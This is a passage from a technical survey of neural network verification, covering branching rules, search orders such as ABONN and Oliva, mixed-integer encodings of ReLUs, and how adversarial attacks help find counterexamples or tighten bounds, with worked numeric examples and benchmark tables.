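Several widely used branching rules satisfy the condition. Li and colleagues describe two for input splits. One cuts the longest side of the box. The other uses the linear lower bound a·x + b and cuts the coordinate with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where uᵢ − lᵢ is the length of side i. This product is how much the linear bound can vary along coordinate i.

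For neuron splits, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, present filtered smart branching. The method works in three steps:

1. Give every unstable neuron a cheap score that estimates how much splitting it would raise the proven bound.
2. Keep at most two promising neurons from each layer, and compute proven bounds for both children of each.
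3. Split the neuron whose worse child has the highest bound.

Applying the last step to the example's bounds gives 0.067 for the first neuron, 0.2 for the middle one and −0.133 for the last. The rule picks the middle neuron, and that one split finishes the proof. The calculation doesn't use any achieved value.

Changing the branching rule, by contrast, can greatly change the size of the tree. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the same verifier with filtered smart branching and with BaBSR, an earlier rule that uses only the quickly computed scores. On 100 properties of one CIFAR-10 network, the verifier averaged about 208,000 branches with filtered smart branching and 510,000 with BaBSR.

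### Exceptions to the unchanged tree

The argument fails if the branching rule uses attack data. Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network, a model that operates on nodes and the connections between them, to choose which neuron to split. Its nodes represent the inputs, neurons and output of the network under verification. The output node's features include the subproblem's proven bound and its upper bound, which is an achieved value. A stronger attack changes the upper bound and can therefore change the choice of neuron.

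The learned rule roughly halved both the number of branches and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule of the time. The rule also takes as input the limits on every neuron and the solution of the relaxed problem, so this result doesn't show how much the achieved value contributed, or whether a better attack would lead to better splits.

Attack data could also change the proven bounds, for example through cuts, which are extra linear inequalities that tighten the relaxation. Li and colleagues list two extensions of α,β-CROWN that add cuts, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. If attack points helped to choose the cuts, both the bounds and the tree would depend on the attack. Fixing neuron phases from the activation patterns of attack points, which a later section covers, has the same effect.

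The verifier can also shrink the input set. Li and colleagues' Clip-and-Verify method does this with linear constraints that the verifier would otherwise discard. A linear lower bound on the margin can be such a constraint, because an input can be a counterexample only if the bound is zero or negative there. The previous section's hard case for gradients, h(x) = 0.3 − 8ReLU(x − 0.95), has the lower bound 0.1 − 0.2x on [−1, 1]. Any counterexample must have x ≥ 0.5, so the verifier can drop three quarters of the interval without running an attack.

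In the optimisation task, the incumbent can replace 0 in this calculation, so the attack does affect how much the verifier removes. An attack stuck on the flat part of h gives the value 0.3, and the condition 0.1 − 0.2x ≤ 0.3 holds on the whole interval, so it removes nothing. The value −0.1, which h attains at x = 1, gives the condition x ≥ 1. This leaves only x = 1, so the minimum must be there.

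The argument can also fail when a verifier adjusts its effort as it runs. In the settings for the ACAS Xu benchmark, α,β-CROWN switches to stronger bounding after 20 seconds. An attack that used part of that time would leave time for fewer splits before the switch and change the tree. De Palma and colleagues' verifier increases its bounding effort when tighter bounds look more worthwhile than further splits. It judges this from the subproblem with the lowest bound in the current batch, so processing subproblems in a different order could also change the tree.

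Under a time limit, running attacks can change the result from "verified" to "unknown" if a true property takes nearly the whole limit to prove.

### When the property fails

If a counterexample x′ exists, the subproblem that contains it can never have a positive proven lower bound, because the bound cannot exceed f(x′), which is zero or negative. Splitting that subproblem puts x′ in one of the children, so the list of open subproblems never becomes empty. The search can then end with a definite answer only if the verifier evaluates an input that violates the property.

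De Palma and colleagues write that the search terminates when the incumbent "becomes positive". They must mean "negative", because a positive achieved value does not settle whether the property holds.

Early verifiers differed in how soon they could find such an input. Bunel and colleagues compare Planet and Reluplex. Planet assigns phases to the neurons one at a time and checks after each assignment whether the linear constraints can still all be satisfied. It returns a counterexample only after assigning a phase to every neuron, and it has no separate search for a violating input that could end the run early.

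Reluplex keeps a tentative value for every input and neuron, and repeatedly repairs the constraints that those values break. If all the constraints hold at once, the values describe a real run of the network that violates the property. Bunel and colleagues treat this repair as equivalent to searching for an achieved value below 0.

Waiting for a complete assignment can take a long time. In the image problems that Lu and Kumar used for training, a typical subproblem had about 1,300 unstable neurons. Each split fixes one of them directly and perhaps others indirectly, so a single path through the tree could be hundreds of splits long. Evaluating a well-chosen input at each subproblem could end the search much earlier.

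### Candidates from the relaxed problem

As with the margin h, computing a proven bound can also produce an input worth trying. To get the bound, the verifier minimises the margin over a relaxed version of the network. The solution consists of an allowed input and neuron outputs that lie inside the ReLU triangles but may not match the real network's. The verifier keeps only the input and runs the real network on it to get an achieved value.

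The violated example, g(x) = f(x) − 0.25, shows how well this can work. With the full triangle for each neuron, the lowest relaxed margin at a given x is

−1.45 − 1.8x + 2ReLU(x + 0.5) + 2ReLU(x − 0.5).

The two positively weighted neurons are represented exactly, because the lower edges of the triangle coincide with the ReLU. Only the middle neuron contributes an error. The expression equals 0.35 at x = −1, −0.55 at x = −0.5, −0.35 at x = 0.5 and 0.75 at x = 1. Its minimum is at x = −0.5. Running the real network there gives g(−0.5) = −0.05, so the verifier has a counterexample before it makes any split.

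Bound propagation gives a less precise candidate, because it keeps only one lower line per neuron. The resulting bound on the margin is a single straight line, which is lowest at an end of the interval unless it is flat. The table compares the candidates at the root. The slopes α₁ and α₃ belong to the lower lines of the first and last neurons:

| Relaxation | Proven bound on g | Candidate | g at the candidate | PGD from the candidate |
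|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full triangles | −0.55 | x = −0.5 | −0.05 | not needed |
| Lines with α₁ = 0.9, α₃ = 0 | −0.55 | none, the line is flat | – | – |
| Lines with α₁ = 1, α₃ = 0 | −0.65 | x = −1 | 0.35 | finds a counterexample |
| Lines with α₁ = 0, α₃ = 0 | −3.25 | x = 1 | 0.75 | approaches 0.15 at x = 0.5 |

The third row shows the benefit of continuing with PGD. The candidate x = −1 satisfies the property, but the margin falls as x increases from there. With the same step sizes as before, PGD moves to −0.75, −0.625 and −0.5625, where g is 0.15, 0.05 and exactly 0. Under the strict requirement, g = 0 counts as a violation, and the next step lowers g to −0.025.

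In the fourth row, the looser bound leads to the wrong end of the interval, and PGD settles in the local minimum that contains no counterexample. The flat line in the second row shows that even a tight bound may not give a useful candidate.

De Palma and colleagues describe the evaluation step for two verifiers. The complete verifier BaBSR, which shares its name with its branching rule, solves the relaxed problem exactly with a linear-programming solver and evaluates the network at the solution. Their verifier, BaDNB, uses a faster method that splits the relaxed problem into one piece per layer and adjusts a set of multipliers until the pieces agree. It usually stops before they agree completely, but the first layer's piece still minimises a linear function over the allowed inputs, so its solution is an allowed input, though not necessarily the best one for the relaxed problem.

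Neither verifier, as described, starts an attack from that input. Li and colleagues run PGD on each subdomain in the same way as in the initial attack. Starting one of those runs from the relaxed solution would combine the two methods with little extra computation, because the verifier has already found that input.

After neuron splits, the candidate may lie outside the subproblem that produced it. In the impossible case from the first section, a verifier that ignores the split conditions minimises −0.2 − 2.8x and gets the candidate x = 1, where the real margin is 1.0. This margin gives no information about the impossible case, which contains no inputs, but it is still a valid achieved value for the whole problem, because x = 1 is in X and the incumbent can come from any input in X.

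### The minimise mode

α,β-CROWN also offers the optimisation task directly. Li and colleagues introduce this mode with model predictive control, a method in which a controller predicts the effects of possible actions over a short horizon and picks the cheapest sequence. They write the total cost as one function of the action sequence, with the system's dynamics inside it. The dynamics may be a neural network, in which case gradient descent alone would typically reach only a local minimum.

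The solver runs PGD in each subdomain to find an achieved value, and it discards subdomains by comparing their bounds with the incumbent. It stops when it reaches its computation budget.

In a one-step example, the next state has two components, and the task is to minimise the first plus half the second. The control input must lie between −5 and 5, and the first component of the next state must stay below 2. The solver returns the best value as `primal_value` and the control input that attains it as `x_best`. If the cost isn't linear in the outputs, the user has to build it into the network as an extra output.

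Every candidate must also satisfy the limit on the next state. Projection keeps the control input between −5 and 5, but an input in that range can still push the next state past 2. The cost of such an input is not an achieved value, however low it is.

One of the tutorial's scripts prints the returned value as "Minimum cost found", but the value alone doesn't prove that no lower one exists. The gap between the value and the lower bound limits how far the value can be above the true minimum, and Li and colleagues describe a small gap as an optimality certificate. In the running example, PGD finds the value 0.203 at x = −0.503, and the lower bound after one split is 0.2, so the value is at most 0.003 above the minimum. Before the split, the bound was −0.3, which guaranteed only that the value was within 0.503 of the minimum.

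The certificate remains valid if the search stops early, though the gap may be large. Wang and colleagues likewise note that in verification, the lowest proven bound over the subdomains explored so far is valid whenever the search stops.

The tutorial's examples print the achieved value but not the gap. To get the opposite bound, a user can call the interface's separate bounding mode on the same objective. By default, this mode refines its bounds with branch and bound for up to 360 seconds. In the one-step example, a lower bound computed without the limit on the next state would still be valid, because removing a restriction cannot raise the minimum. The resulting gap might be too large, but never too small.

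## Searching first where a counterexample seems likely

At each step of branch and bound, the verifier picks one open subproblem. If the property holds, the order in which it picks them makes no difference in principle, because it has to work through the same tree either way.

If the property fails, the order in which the verifier searches subproblems can determine how long the search takes. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states that the original problem has a counterexample if and only if at least one subproblem has one. The search can therefore stop as soon as it finds a counterexample in one subproblem, and time spent on the others doesn't help find it.

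### First come, deepest first, worst bound first

Bunel and colleagues put this choice in a separate function, `pick_out`, and note that it can use the results of earlier bound computations.

The simplest order is to process subproblems first come, first served. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives an example of a complete verifier that does this, using interval arithmetic for the bounds and halving the input set at each split. Every subproblem is eventually processed, but the search finishes each level of the tree before it starts the next. If the first counterexample appears at depth 15 and no subproblem is eliminated earlier, the verifier bounds 32,767 subproblems before it reaches that level.

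Depth-first order always takes the most recently created subproblem. It can reach level 15 after 15 splits, and it stores at most one waiting sibling per level. But if it enters a branch that contains no counterexample, it has to prove that whole branch before it can try another. With input splits, that proof may never finish. If the margin just touches zero at one point in the branch, the verifier can keep halving the interval around that point and never reach a clear counterexample in another branch.

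Worst-bound-first order picks the subproblem with the lowest proven bound. In the optimisation task this is well justified, because the verifier can raise the bound for the whole problem only by working on that subproblem. In the yes-or-no task, it relies on a guess that a violation is most likely where the bound is lowest.

The choice among the three orders matters less on parallel hardware. Xu and colleagues' verifier processes subproblems in batches to keep a graphics processor busy, and if the entire list fits in one batch, the order makes no difference.

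### ABONN

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, turned the guess into a score. Their verifier, ABONN, splits on neurons and gives each open subproblem the value

score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min.

Here depth is the number of splits that led to the subproblem, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and p is the subproblem's proven bound. The most negative bound, p_min, scales the second term to between 0 and 1. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. A subproblem with a positive bound scores minus infinity. If the input that minimises the relaxed problem is a real counterexample, the score is plus infinity and the search ends.

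The two terms are there for different reasons. More splits leave fewer neurons to relax, so a bound that is still negative deep in the tree is less likely to be a false alarm. A more negative bound is supposed to mean the subproblem is closer to a real violation.

ABONN uses the score in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each round starts at the root and walks down the tree. At a subproblem that already has children, the search moves to the child with the larger value of

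score + c · √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of subproblems created so far in the parent's part of the tree, n is the number in the child's part, and c is 0.2 by default. When the walk reaches a subproblem without children, ABONN splits it, bounds both halves, and passes the higher of their scores back up to the root.

The second term, the exploration term, favours the less explored branch. Suppose a parent's subtree holds 20 subproblems, 15 under one child and 4 under the other. The exploration terms are then about 0.13 and 0.24, so the search takes the second child unless its score is more than 0.12 lower than the first's.

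Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Two of the networks classify MNIST images (handwritten digits) and three classify CIFAR-10 images. One baseline was a first-come verifier with the same bounding methods and the same rule for choosing neurons, and the other was α,β-CROWN. The table gives the number of problems each one solved:

| Network | Problems | First come | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
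|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |

ABONN solved slightly fewer MNIST problems than the first-come baseline but more than three times as many CIFAR-10 problems. This comparison is cleaner than the one with α,β-CROWN, because ABONN and the baseline differ only in their search order. The paper lists an eight-core processor and no graphics processor, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

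The paper gives inconsistent figures for its largest speedups over the first-come baseline. The abstract reports up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, while the results discussion reports 1 to 5 times and 20 to 80 times, respectively.

Fukuda and colleagues report results separately for violated and satisfied properties on two of the networks. On the two-layer MNIST network, ABONN's times were more consistent than the baseline's for violated properties and almost identical to the baseline's for satisfied ones. On the deep CIFAR-10 network, ABONN was faster in both cases. They call the gain on satisfied properties surprising and suggest that the new search order led DeepSplit, the rule for choosing neurons, to better choices. That would require DeepSplit's choice for a given subproblem to depend on what the search had already visited, but the paper defines the rule as a function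 of the subproblem alone, so the cause remains unclear.

### Oliva

Much the same team then published *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025). Their verifier, Oliva, keeps ABONN's score but replaces its tree search. They prove that Oliva is sound and complete by arguing that it changes only the order in which it visits nodes.

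The greedy variant drops the exploration term and always moves to the child with the higher score. Because scores pass back up the tree, it reaches the highest-scoring open subproblem overall.

The randomised variant borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that often accepts worse choices at first and rarely does so later. It keeps a temperature T, which starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% in each round. At each fork it computes

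q = exp(−(difference between the two scores) / T).

With probability q, the search picks a child by coin toss, and otherwise it takes the one with the higher score. If the scores differ by 0.1, the lower-scoring child has a 45% chance of being picked at the start, 38% after 100 rounds and about 6% after 300. A child that the verifier has proved safe scores minus infinity, which makes q zero, so the search never goes back to it.

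The experiments covered 690 problems on five networks of the same types, again with 1,000 seconds per problem and no graphics processor listed. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of the allowed image change so that the first-come baseline needed at least one split. Greedy Oliva solved 539 problems, randomised Oliva 510, NeuralSAT (a verifier from George Mason University) 343, α,β-CROWN 307, and the first-come baseline 276. Nearly all of Oliva's lead came from CIFAR-10, as the greedy variant solved 162 of the 178 MNIST problems and the first-come baseline solved 161.

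The greedy variant's median speedup over the first-come baseline was 2.2 times and its mean was 7.3 times. The largest was 81 times, and in the worst case Oliva was about 50 times slower. The next table gives mean speedups separately for properties that failed and properties that held:

| Network | Violated, greedy | Violated, randomised | Satisfied, greedy | Satisfied, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
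| MNIST, 2 layers | 4.29 | 5.99 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 3.07 | 5.32 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 2.86 | 4.05 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Gains are larger when a counterexample exists and values are nearer 1 when none does, which broadly fits the theory. The gains of 40% to 50% on satisfied properties for two CIFAR-10 networks are as hard to explain as ABONN's.

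The violated columns cover only problems where the baseline also found a counterexample. This is probably why their speedups are so much lower than the overall means, which reach 13.7 on the base CIFAR-10 network. The largest speedups seem to come from problems where the baseline ran out of time.

Neither Oliva nor the first-come baseline begins with an attack, so PGD might have found some of Oliva's early counterexamples within seconds. If so, a verifier that attacks first would gain less from a better search order. But not all of these counterexamples were easy to find, since NeuralSAT did begin with a random attack and greedy Oliva solved 226 problems that NeuralSAT did not.

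Zhang and colleagues also compared randomised Oliva with ABONN on 34 violated problems. On the harder ones, which took more than 300 seconds, ABONN often failed to find a counterexample while repeated runs of Oliva succeeded. In one case ABONN still failed when allowed to run past the time limit. However, the comparison favours Oliva because each repeat adds to its running time.

### What a very negative bound signals

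Both verifiers assume that a very negative bound indicates a real violation. In the previous section's notation, a subproblem's proven bound is m − e, where m is its true minimum and e is the looseness of the bound. The bound can be very negative because m is low or because e is large, but only m determines whether a counterexample exists. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for a fixed bounding method, the bound correlates with the network's true output range. That supports the ranking only if e is similar across subproblems.

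A small network shows how the ranking can go wrong. Take

k(x) = −0.45 − 0.8x + 2ReLU(x + 0.5) − 5ReLU(x − 0.45) + 5ReLU(x − 0.55)

on [−1, 1]. For x below 0 the last two neurons are inactive and k equals g, the violated example, whose minimum is −0.05 at x = −0.5. For x above 0 the margin never falls below 0.55. The last two neurons nearly cancel there, but a relaxation that treats them separately cannot use this. Cutting at x = 0 gives:

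| Half | Proven bound | True minimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| [0, 1] | −0.30 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The scores use λ = 0.5, the root bound of −0.92 as p_min, and a depth of one split out of three neurons. Both worst-bound-first order and the combined score pick the safe half. The verifier cuts it at 0.5, proves both pieces, and then returns to the left half, where a cut at −0.5 exposes the counterexample. It computes seven bounds, compared with five if it had taken the left half first. PGD would probably have found the counterexample at once from a start in the left half.

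The depth term is meant to correct for looseness, but at the default setting it has little influence except between subproblems with nearly equal bound terms. The wide CIFAR-10 network has 6,244 ReLUs, so a subproblem 20 splits deep has a depth term of about 0.003 before weighting, while the bound term can range from 0 to 1.

Both verifiers also use only the sign of the result when they evaluate the relaxed problem's solution on the real network. They treat an achieved value of 0.01 the same as one of 2, although the smaller value is better evidence of a nearby violation.

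### The ablations

Zhang and colleagues varied λ in the greedy variant on the wide CIFAR-10 network. The two extremes amount to a test of the simple search orders. With λ = 0 the score uses only the bound, which is worst-bound-first order. With λ = 1 it uses only depth, which is close to depth-first order. The mean speedups over first come were:

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
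| Speedup | 3.39 | 4.04 | 4.24 | 4.69 | 4.23 | 4.21 | 4.13 |

Every setting beats first-come order, and worst-bound-first improves on it least. Ignoring the bound entirely gives 4.13, which is most of the best mixture's gain. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from getting deep into the tree quickly, where few neurons remain relaxed and the relaxed solution is more often a real counterexample. The bound seems to help, but less than the verifiers' rationale implies.

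The test used only 25 problems, 12 of which the first-come baseline had left undecided, so a few large ratios could shift these means. The depth term is so small that the settings from 0.2 to 0.8 should also rank most subproblems in the same order, so the peak at 0.5 looks partly like noise. Fukuda and colleagues also found λ = 0.5 best for ABONN. Removing the exploration term gave slightly better results in one of their three tests and worse results in the other two.

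On this small sample, the randomised Oliva setting that relied least on the score did best. When the temperature T shrank by 0.1% per round, the mean speed was 1.07 times that of the greedy variant, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 times when T shrank by 1% to 5% per round. At 0.1% per round, T is still about 0.37 after 1,000 rounds, and most of the trees in the experiments had at most 1,000 subproblems, so the search ignored the score in a large share of its choices throughout.

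### Later use

The general idea is older than ABONN. Zhang and colleagues credit Guo and colleagues (2021) with "eager falsification", which treats each wrong label as a separate subproblem and starts with the labels most similar to the correct one. BaB-Attack, covered in a later section, looks for counterexamples with beam search.

ACT, a 2026 competition entrant from the University of New South Wales, adopted the newer methods. Its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues lists tree-search exploration, falsification by stochastic optimisation and eager falsification among the sources of its search design. ACT's developers, Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui, also helped create ABONN and Oliva, so this is not independent adoption. No other entrant's description mentions ordering subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample.

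ACT came tenth of thirteen, but it entered only 14 benchmarks and its rank depends on its whole design, so the result does not test the search order. *Order Leading Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification*, a 2025 tutorial at the software engineering conference ASE, also applies the score to incremental verification, which reuses earlier results after a network changes slightly.

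## Using samples to simplify exact mixed-integer solving

The verifiers in the previous section run their own branch and bound. Another approach is to encode the whole network as a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and let a general-purpose optimiser do the splitting and bounding. This gives exact answers, but the running time can grow exponentially with the number of 0-1 variables. Attacks and samples can give the optimiser a better starting point or reduce the number of variables.

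Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, after using bound propagation to tighten the limits on each neuron. Three of the thirteen entrants in 2026 list a licence for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, though one can run without it.

### Encoding a ReLU with a 0-1 variable

Take a neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and call its output y. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, use an encoding from an earlier verifier, MIPVerify. It adds a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive:

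y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y = z. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. A stable neuron needs no 0-1 variable, so there is one for each neuron that the verifier could not prove stable, and k such variables allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of values.

The optimiser first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the constraints then gives exactly the triangle relaxation, so on the three-neuron example the optimiser starts from that relaxation's bound of −0.3. Setting one a to 0 and then to 1 is the same as splitting that neuron.

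Loose limits weaken this starting bound. Dutta and colleagues use a single large constant M in place of −l and u, and suggest estimating M from the weights and the input box. With M = 10 for the middle neuron of the example, the upper line rises from 0.5(x + 1) to 0.5(x + 10), and the starting bound falls from −0.3 to −9.3.

Some unstable neurons don't need a 0-1 variable. In the example, the first and last neurons have positive weights, so minimising the margin already pushes their outputs down to the true ReLU values. So a single 0-1 variable, for the middle neuron, gives the exact minimum of 0.2. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) revisits this approach, called partial MIP, which gives 0-1 variables only to selected neurons and leaves the rest relaxed.

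### Starting solutions and cutoffs

Finding any feasible solution to a general MIP is NP-complete, but Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* that it is easy for networks, because every valid input supplies one. Running the network on the input gives each neuron's output and phase, and so the value of every variable.

For example, one of the earlier PGD runs ended at x = 0.503. All three neurons are active there, so each a is 1, and the outputs are 1.003, 0.503 and 0.003. The margin is 0.404. The optimiser can take this solution as its first incumbent instead of searching for a feasible one.

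This kind of warm start helps only in the optimisation task. In the yes-or-no task, the MIP usually includes the constraint f ≤ 0, so an attack point with a positive margin is not a solution.

During the search, the inputs from relaxed solutions can supply further feasible solutions. BaBSR and BaDNB also evaluate these inputs. Any random input could supply a feasible solution too, but Serra and colleagues found that inputs from relaxed solutions work better in practice.

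The verifier can also use the best margin found so far to set a cutoff c slightly below it. It then adds the constraint that the margin must be at most c and checks whether any solution exists, instead of searching for the minimum. If a solution exists, the optimiser can stop at the first one it finds. If none exists, c is a proven lower bound on the margin.

### Sherlock

Sherlock, the range-finding tool by Dutta and colleagues, is built on cutoffs. Written for a minimum, its procedure is:

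1. Choose an allowed input.
2. Compute the gradient there and write down the linear inequalities that describe the inputs with the same activation pattern. Minimise the margin over that piece with a linear program, which needs no 0-1 variables. Repeat from the new point until the improvement becomes too small.
3. Ask the MIP optimiser whether any allowed input has a margin at least δ below the best value so far.
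4. If so, return to step 2 from that input. If not, the best value minus δ is a proven bound.

In the example, all three neurons are active at the starting point x = 0.8, and the piece containing it runs from 0.5 to 1. The linear program moves to x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.4. With δ = 0.01, the MIP then searches for an input with a margin of 0.39 or less. It might return x = −0.7, where the margin is 0.36. The next linear program moves to x = −0.5, where the margin is 0.2. No input has a margin of 0.19 or less, so the search ends with the minimum known to lie between 0.19 and 0.2.

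Every successful MIP query lowers the best value by at least δ, so the procedure must terminate. This guarantee is weak on its own, since with Sherlock's setting of δ = 0.001, a start 1 above the minimum could in theory need 1,000 queries. On randomly generated networks, the average number of iterations was between 2 and 24, depending on network type, although one network needed 407.

The number and density of the connections mattered far more. For networks with ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons, Sherlock had 20 minutes per network:

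| Share of weights that are not zero | Networks solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99 |
| 20% | 8 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 0 |

Sherlock did better on networks trained to imitate known functions of two inputs. It found the output range of each of the six networks, the largest with 1,500 neurons, in under ten minutes, while Reluplex finished two of them within an hour. Reluplex answers only yes-or-no questions, so Dutta and colleagues had to call it repeatedly on ever smaller intervals, though they gave it a tolerance ten times looser than Sherlock's.

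They also used the ranges to prove robustness. For an image of a 5 in which a block of 5 × 10 pixels could change, the score for "5" never fell below 9.62 and no other digit's score rose above 5.71, so no change to the block can alter the label.

Dutta and colleagues say that a single MIP could compute the range directly but would take a lot of computation. They do not time it, so their experiments show that Sherlock beats Reluplex but not how much the local search contributes.

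### Capping the distance to the nearest counterexample

To find the smallest change to an input x₀ that makes the requirement fail, the verifier minimises the distance from x₀ subject to f(x) ≤ 0. If an attack finds a counterexample at distance d, the nearest counterexample is at most d away, so the verifier can restrict the search to a ball of radius d around x₀ without excluding it.

In the violated example g(x) = f(x) − 0.25, the margin at x₀ = −0.9 is 0.27. If an attack finds x = −0.5, it has moved a distance of 0.4. The ball of radius 0.4 around x₀, restricted to X, is [−1, −0.5]. All three neurons are provably inactive there, so the MIP has no 0-1 variables left and reduces to finding the smallest x with −0.45 − 0.8x ≤ 0, which is x = −0.5625, at a distance of 0.3375.

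The quality of the attack determines how much the problem shrinks:

| Counterexample found | Distance from −0.9 | Remaining inputs | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | [−1, 1] | 3 |
| x = −0.46 | 0.44 | [−1, −0.46] | 1 |
| x = −0.5 | 0.4 | [−1, −0.5] | 0 |
| x = −0.55 | 0.35 | [−1, −0.55] | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues built this idea into a tool called Agrify. It runs PGD to get a distance, bounds every neuron within that distance by a fast symbolic method, and passes the resulting MIP to Gurobi. They compared it with MIPVerify and with Venus, a verifier that uses dependencies between neurons to cut down the search. The table gives total times for about 100 handwritten digits per network, where each pixel could change by up to 15 of its 255 levels:

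| ReLUs in network | Images with no counterexample | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3 | 203 s | 1,452 s | 50 s |
| 60 | 12 | 566 s | 2,262 s | 67 s |
| 1,024 | 15 | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | 5,032 s |
| 500, trained to resist attacks | 94 | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | 36,377 s |

The abstract reports speedups of up to 69 times, but the largest ratio between these totals is about 35. Venus was faster on three of the four networks, but its task was easier because it stops at any counterexample, while Agrify and MIPVerify look for the nearest one.

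The last row is the most impressive and the hardest to credit to the attack. For 94 of its 98 images, no counterexample exists within 15 levels, so any that PGD found must be further away. The resulting cap was larger than the limit MIPVerify already had, so it could not have helped. The gain probably comes from Agrify's way of bounding neurons, which takes less computation, but Zhu and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

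For the same reason, the cap doesn't help decide whether a counterexample exists within a fixed radius. A counterexample inside the radius ends the search, and one outside it gives a larger ball than the one the verifier is already searching.

The cap is valid only if the attack and the MIP search for the same classes of counterexample and measure distance in the same way. By default, Agrify's MIP searches only for inputs that the network assigns to the runner-up class, so a counterexample assigned to another class could set the cap too low. An infeasible MIP also rules out only counterexamples in the runner-up class. Agrify takes its cap from the largest change to any pixel, but the worked example in the paper minimises the sum of the changes.

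*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (March 2026) speeds up the search for this distance in a different way. Its method, implemented in the verifier Marabou, records combinations of phases found to be impossible and reuses them in later queries. Reuse remains valid when the radius shrinks, because a combination that is impossible in a ball is also impossible in any smaller ball inside it.

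### Eager falsification

A classifier with ten classes can misclassify an input in nine ways, and a verifier can give each wrong class its own MIP with a single linear condition on the output. If one of these MIPs has a solution, the verifier can skip the rest. In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Wan and colleagues rank the wrong classes so that the verifier checks the most likely misclassification first.

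The most likely mistake can depend on how much the image may change, so Guo and colleagues rejected ranking the classes by their scores on a single sample, the unchanged image, which would start with the second-highest-scoring class. For one image of a 7, the unchanged scores put 3 first and 9 second, but their method put 9 first at a radius of 7 pixel levels.

Their alternative uses proven ranges in place of samples. If a wrong class has scores between l_s and u_s over the whole ball, and the right class has scores between l_r and u_r, then

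affinity = u_s − l_r if u_s ≥ l_r, and −∞ otherwise.

An affinity of −∞ means the wrong class can never score higher than the right class, so the verifier drops it. In the paper's example, the right class has a range of 1 to 14 and the wrong classes have ranges of 4 to 24, −11 to 0, and −4 to 8. Their affinities are 23, −∞ and 7, so the verifier checks only the first and third wrong classes, in that order.

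Guo and colleagues added the method to four existing verifiers and ran them on 100 digit images per network. They report speedup as the time saved divided by the new time, so a value of 1 means the verifier ran twice as fast. The largest values were 36.63 for MIPVerify, 4.55 for Neurify and 218 for DeepZ, an incomplete verifier.

Most of the gain came from dropping classes. Neurify already dropped impossible classes, so its 4.55 is the best measure of the ordering's effect. DeepZ gained most when the radius was small and many classes were impossible. On a network with 48 ReLUs, its time fell from 19.2 seconds to 1.4 seconds at a radius of 1 but did not improve at a radius of 9. The method changes only the order of the remaining checks, so a sound verifier stays sound.

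Targeted attacks on each class would give another way to rank the classes, by the lowest margin achieved against each one. This ranking would account for the radius, as the affinity does. The attacks could also find a counterexample before any MIP runs, but they could not rule out a class, because that requires a proof.

### Showing that neurons are unstable

Before building a MIP, a verifier may spend considerable time trying to prove neurons stable, since each success removes a 0-1 variable. The exact method solves two optimisation problems per neuron to find the minimum and maximum of its pre-activation. If the neuron is unstable, the attempt must fail.

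Two inputs can show in advance that a neuron is unstable if its pre-activation is negative at one and positive at the other. In the example, the PGD runs ended at x = −0.503 and x = 0.503. The first neuron's pre-activation is −0.003 at the first input and 1.003 at the second, the middle neuron's is −0.503 and 0.503, and the last neuron's is −1.003 and 0.003. These two inputs therefore prove all three neurons unstable, so the verifier can skip six optimisation problems that could not have removed a variable.

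The saving can be large. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) limits one of Marabou's tightening passes to 2 seconds per ReLU. That pass could take 43 minutes of computing time for 1,300 unstable neurons, the typical number in Lu and Kumar's training problems.

A single sample also helps. If a neuron is active at one known input, its maximum is positive, so a verifier only needs to solve for the minimum to determine whether the neuron is stable. The neuron is stable if the minimum is zero or more, and unstable otherwise. The verifier may still want both limits for an unstable neuron, because tighter limits improve the relaxation, as the example with M = 10 showed.

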